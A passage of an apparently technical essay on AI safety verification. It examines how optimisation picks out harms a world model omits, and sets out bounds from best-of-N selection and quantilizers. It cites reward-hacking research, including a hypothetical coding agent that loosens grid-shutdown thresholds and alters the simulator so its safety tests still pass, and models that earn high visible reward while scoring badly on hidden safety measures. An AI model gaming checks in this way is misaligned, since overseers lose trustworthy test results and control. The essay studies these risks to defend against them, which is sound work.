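This works for uncertainties that the engineers can describe. For a missing pathway, they need a number from another source, as Everett and Dezfuli do for their "unknown" cause. Suppose the engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits something serious, and they have no evidence about how much harm would follow. The lowest risk they can then guarantee is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerated risk. They can give this guarantee honestly, but it depends almost entirely on their estimate of the omission rather than on the proof.

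The reply about predictability is more original. Many frightening scenarios involve an AI system reliably carrying out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such plans are possible only if the world is predictable enough to model, so anyone who fears these systems should also expect that adequate world models can exist.

This reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model even in principle. But a planner needs to know much less than a verifier, just as a burglar has to find only one open window while the owner has to check them all. A planner can also change course when something unexpected happens, so a plan can succeed without an accurate forecast of every step. Even if a powerful AI system had a good model of the world, people might not be able to extract it in a form they could check. The reply also does not apply to accidents such as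 water hammer, which nobody plans.

The remaining reply is that every other method rests on assumptions too. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

Every method relies on assumptions, but different methods rely on different ones. Of a safety proof, a trial that counts every spill, and a kerb around the tank, only the proof requires a complete list of causes. Combining the three gives better protection than the proof alone, because a single omission is less likely to make them all fail.

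For very small risks, though, Dalrymple and colleagues have a strong argument for using a model, because no developer can test a new controller for long enough to do without one. The developer must then defend a judgement about what the model leaves out, and the evidence for that judgement is much better for an acid plant than for an AI system with no close predecessor.

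## When the system selects plans that pass the proof

The strength of an omitted pathway can depend on the AI system under study, because a system that searches for high-scoring plans may favour the ones that cause harm through that pathway. By contrast, the strength of Fisher's gene, if it existed, did not depend on what Cornfield concluded about smoking.

Suppose a program plans how to run the acid plant's pump for a year. It considers many plans, discards any that the verifier rejects, and scores the rest by how steady they keep the acid level. The proven risk of 10⁻⁶ holds for every plan that passes. The plan that keeps the level steadiest switches the pump on and off rapidly, and it passes because the world model contains no pipe that could break.

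Human engineers seldom choose rapid switching. If 1 in 10,000 of their plans uses it, and each such plan has a 1% chance per year of putting acid on the floor, then water hammer adds an annual risk of 10⁻⁶, averaged across the plants they run. That is about a hundredth of the safety margin. But a program that always picks the highest-scoring plan will choose rapid switching everywhere. The share of deployments in which the pathway is active, ε, then rises from 0.0001 to 1, and the added risk rises to 1%, a hundred times the tolerated risk.

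A benchmark that is correct for the engineers' plants would understate the risk under the new program by a factor of 10,000, even though the pipes are the same. This would happen even if the program had no information about pipes, as long as the plans that score well also crack joints. Selection can also reduce the risk. If the program scored plans by how little they wear out the pump's motor, it would select plans that avoid rapid switching, and ε would fall below the engineers' rate.

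### Optimising an incomplete objective

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They apply it to the safety specification. A simple proxy for harm may agree with people's judgement in normal situations but stop agreeing once a system optimises for the proxy, so a system that plans well may need a very accurate specification. The same reasoning applies to the world model.

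They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which reduces the pressure to optimise further. The acid plant's specification meets this condition, since a plan either passes or fails. But the separate score for steadiness creates pressure to optimise because it favours some passing plans over others.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value, with limited resources forcing trade-offs between all of them. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in its objective.

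Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but only revenue and engagement are in the objective. None of the four values can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Someone who checked the system only in its early stages would have seen it improve.

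The theorem applies when the missing attributes compete with the ones in the objective. The condition of the acid plant's pipe competes with steadiness, because a steadier level means more pressure waves.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold every missing attribute at its starting value, which they admit is hard when nobody has a full list. The other is to revise the objective regularly, which works if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react. However, the people in their model can see the whole state of the world, including the attributes they left out, whereas nobody at the acid plant would see the joint weakening.

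*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe, although random or simple behaviour would be safe. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and has to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent makes two changes that an incompetent agent could not: it loosens the thresholds that trigger the shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

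Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information a safe objective must contain, and they argue that this amount would be prohibitive in practice. The basic version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. They relax this by letting similar outcomes share a value, but people's judgements probably generalise more widely than that, so it is uncertain how much information would be needed in practice. A more encouraging theorem shows that, under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can lead to better results than uninformed behaviour, provided that the system optimises it weakly enough.

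### The best of N plans

One way to weaken optimisation is to limit how many plans the system considers. Suppose the program draws N plans from some base distribution, such as the plans that human engineers would write, and picks the one with the highest score. It can pick a plan that uses rapid switching only if at least one of the N plans does. If a share ε of the base plans use it, then

P(chosen plan uses rapid switching) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε

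The argument holds for any kind of plan and any scoring method, so choosing the best of N plans makes any given kind of plan at most N times as likely. If an omitted harm has a base rate of 10⁻⁶, its probability therefore stays at or below 10⁻² when N = 10,000. In the acid plant, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 plans uses rapid switching, and 1% of such plans lead to a spill, so the added risk is at most 0.63%.

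N is a density ratio, but it compares the chosen plans with ordinary plans instead of comparing the world with the model. Nobody knows how far the world departs from the model, whereas engineers set N themselves. They can also calculate a tipping point for it. The proven risk plus N times the base rate must not exceed the tolerated risk:

10⁻⁶ + N × 10⁻⁶ ≤ 10⁻⁴

The claim is safe from this pathway for N up to 99.

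Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give an exact formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two outputs have the same score, the best of N is a particular output with probability

Fᴺ − Gᴺ

F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that output, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower, so F − G is the output's base probability. Since F and G are at most 1, Fᴺ − Gᴺ is at most N(F − G), which is the same limit.

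Developers often restrain language models by penalising the KL divergence from a base model instead. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of N has a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier researchers had treated as exact. For N = 10,000, this bound is 8.2. But the KL divergence is an average, so limiting it restrains rare harms poorly. A system restricted only to a KL divergence of 8.2 could cause a harm with a base rate of 10⁻⁶ up to 64% of the time, compared with 1% for the best of 10,000.

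Selection can come close to the limit of N times the base rate. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a system that samples N outputs, discards those that an imperfect safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest score (*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*). Like a proof with an incomplete world model, the filter lets some harmful outputs pass. They construct a case in which the chance of returning a harmful output is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N, so harm becomes likely once N reaches about 1/ε. This can happen even when the average errors of the filter and the score are tiny.

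In one of their simulations, 39% of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The harmful outputs scored lower on average, but their scores varied much more, so the very highest scores tended to come from harmful outputs. The share of returned outputs that were harmful rose from about 2% with a single draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. Choosing at random among the outputs that passed kept the rate close to its starting level, so the increase came from selecting by score.

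The effect was much smaller in real language models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With one scoring model, the share of returned responses that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% for a single draw to 13.4% for the best of 256. With another scoring model, it fell to 6.8%. Both tests used the same responses and filter, so the difference depended on whether unsafe responses tended to score well. The limit of N times the base rate is useful only for harms that are rare to begin with, and here it passes 100% at N = 11.

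### Quantilizers

Choosing the highest-scoring of many plans is riskier than it needs to be. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which ranks the plans in a trusted base distribution by score and chooses at random from the top share q. If q is 0.01, it chooses from the top 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, and Taylor presented it at a workshop in 2016.

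The limit on hidden harm takes two lines to prove. Let P be the base probability of a plan and Q the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Plans below the cut have Q = 0. Those above it keep their relative probabilities, scaled up so that they sum to 1, which multiplies each by 1/q. So for every plan,

Q(plan) ≤ P(plan) ÷ q

Multiplying by the plan's hidden cost and adding up over all plans gives

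Σ Q(plan) × cost(plan) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(plan) × cost(plan)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution P. This holds for any non-negative measure of harm, including harms nobody has thought of. With q = 0.01, an omitted harm with a base rate of 10⁻⁶ has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴. If several plans tie at the cutoff, the bound still holds under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to P.

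A program can apply the same idea to a finite sample by drawing 10,000 plans and choosing at random from the best 100. On average, the spill risks that water hammer adds to the 10,000 plans sum to 0.01. Even if the best 100 carry all of that risk, the program chooses each with probability 1/100, so the expected added risk is at most 10⁻⁴. Choosing the single best plan could add a risk of 10⁻². The randomly chosen plan scores somewhat lower than the best one, since it ranks about 50th on average.

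| How the program chooses | Largest factor | Limit on an omitted harm with base rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One plan at random | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Best of 99 plans | 99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At random from the top 1% | 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Best of 10,000 plans | 10,000 | 10⁻² |
| Best of all possible plans | unlimited | none |

The acid plant's margin is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would narrowly fail to meet it, so q would have to be at least 1/99.

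*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, restates two more of Taylor's results. Among all methods that multiply no plan's probability by more than 1/q, quantilizing gets the highest expected score. Any method that exceeds this factor for some plan has a weaker guarantee, because all the hidden harm might come from that plan. Choosing the best of 100 sampled plans multiplies a plan's probability by at most 100, as does choosing randomly from the top 1%, but it picks a plan outside the top 1% about 37% of the time.

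A pure maximiser puts all its probability on one plan. If engineers would choose that plan once in a billion times, the factor is a billion, and if they would never choose it, the factor has no limit. As the essay points out, subtracting a penalty for unusual plans from the score doesn't solve this, because the program usually still picks a single plan.

Wachi and colleagues prove a related limit for methods that control the average factor instead of the largest one. If selection multiplies the probability of the chosen outputs by C on average, and κ is the share of harmful outputs among those that pass the filter, then the chance of harm exceeds κ by at most

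√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ = 10⁻⁶ and C = 100, this is about 1%, a hundred times the quantilizer's limit. An average factor of 100 allows a few rare plans to become 10,000 times as likely. The method built on this principle kept harm closer to the starting rate when the scoring model favoured unsafe responses. With the other scoring model, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for choosing the highest-scoring of 256 responses.

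### The trusted distribution

All these limits are multiples of the base rate, so they are only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, nobody knows how to write one down, and a natural substitute is a model trained on the actions people take. Such a model may sometimes propose plans that no person would.

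Even with real human plans, a company has to show that the base rate is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that the engineers' plans spill acid less than once in a million years, it would need about three million plant-years without a spill, 100 times as many as it would need to test the 1 in 10,000 claim directly. A quantilizer therefore turns evidence about ordinary plans into a guarantee about selected ones, but the evidence has to be stronger by a factor of 1/q.

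The verifier is also part of the selection. If a fifth of the engineers' plans pass the proof, the top 1% of passing plans may be as little as 0.2% of all plans, and the largest factor rises from 100 to 500. The N in a best-of-N limit must also count the plans the verifier rejected.

The probability of a spill always meets the requirement that costs are never negative, but a cost that weighs harms against benefits may not. The average of such a cost over the base distribution can be low even when some plans do great harm, because equally large benefits from other plans offset that harm. A quantilizer could then select the harmful plans and leave out the beneficial ones.

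### Repeated choices and adaptive search

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, so it multiplies over a sequence. Two choices at q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely, and 20 choices at the milder q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely. This matters for harms that build up, such as a joint that cracks only after weeks of rapid switching. If each choice carries a separate risk and earlier choices do not affect later ones, the risks add up, and the total stays within 1/q times the base total.

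A company can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing once over complete plans for the year, but it then needs a trusted distribution over those plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes by adding an unknown penalty to the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. However, such a penalty depends on the states in the model, and the acid plant's model does not record pipe wear.

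The best-of-N limit also assumes that every candidate comes from the base distribution. If a program revises its best plan 1,000 times, the later plans depend on the scores of the earlier ones, so the limit for N = 1,000 does not apply. Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search, self-refinement and agentic planning from their theory for this reason. They suspect that such methods amplify a filter's errors more than best-of-N does, but have not shown it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) states that most search algorithms of this kind assume that the score is exactly right.

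Training a system to get high scores changes the distribution its plans are drawn from. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this in text versions of small simulated worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Even without extra training, models often earned a high visible reward while scoring badly on the hidden measure. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened this gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and prompting them to explore more did not close it. After such training, a base rate measured on the original model no longer gives a valid bound on the harm.

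*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) takes a different approach that needs no base rate. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large negative reward is possible. After a run of high rewards it has a lot to lose, so it avoids novel schemes, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will not trigger any event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise until a mentor has triggered it. If such a program can recognise the pump being switched 20 times a minute, the agent will not start doing this on its own. But once a mentor has tried it, even for an hour with no visible damage, the guarantee no longer rules it out.
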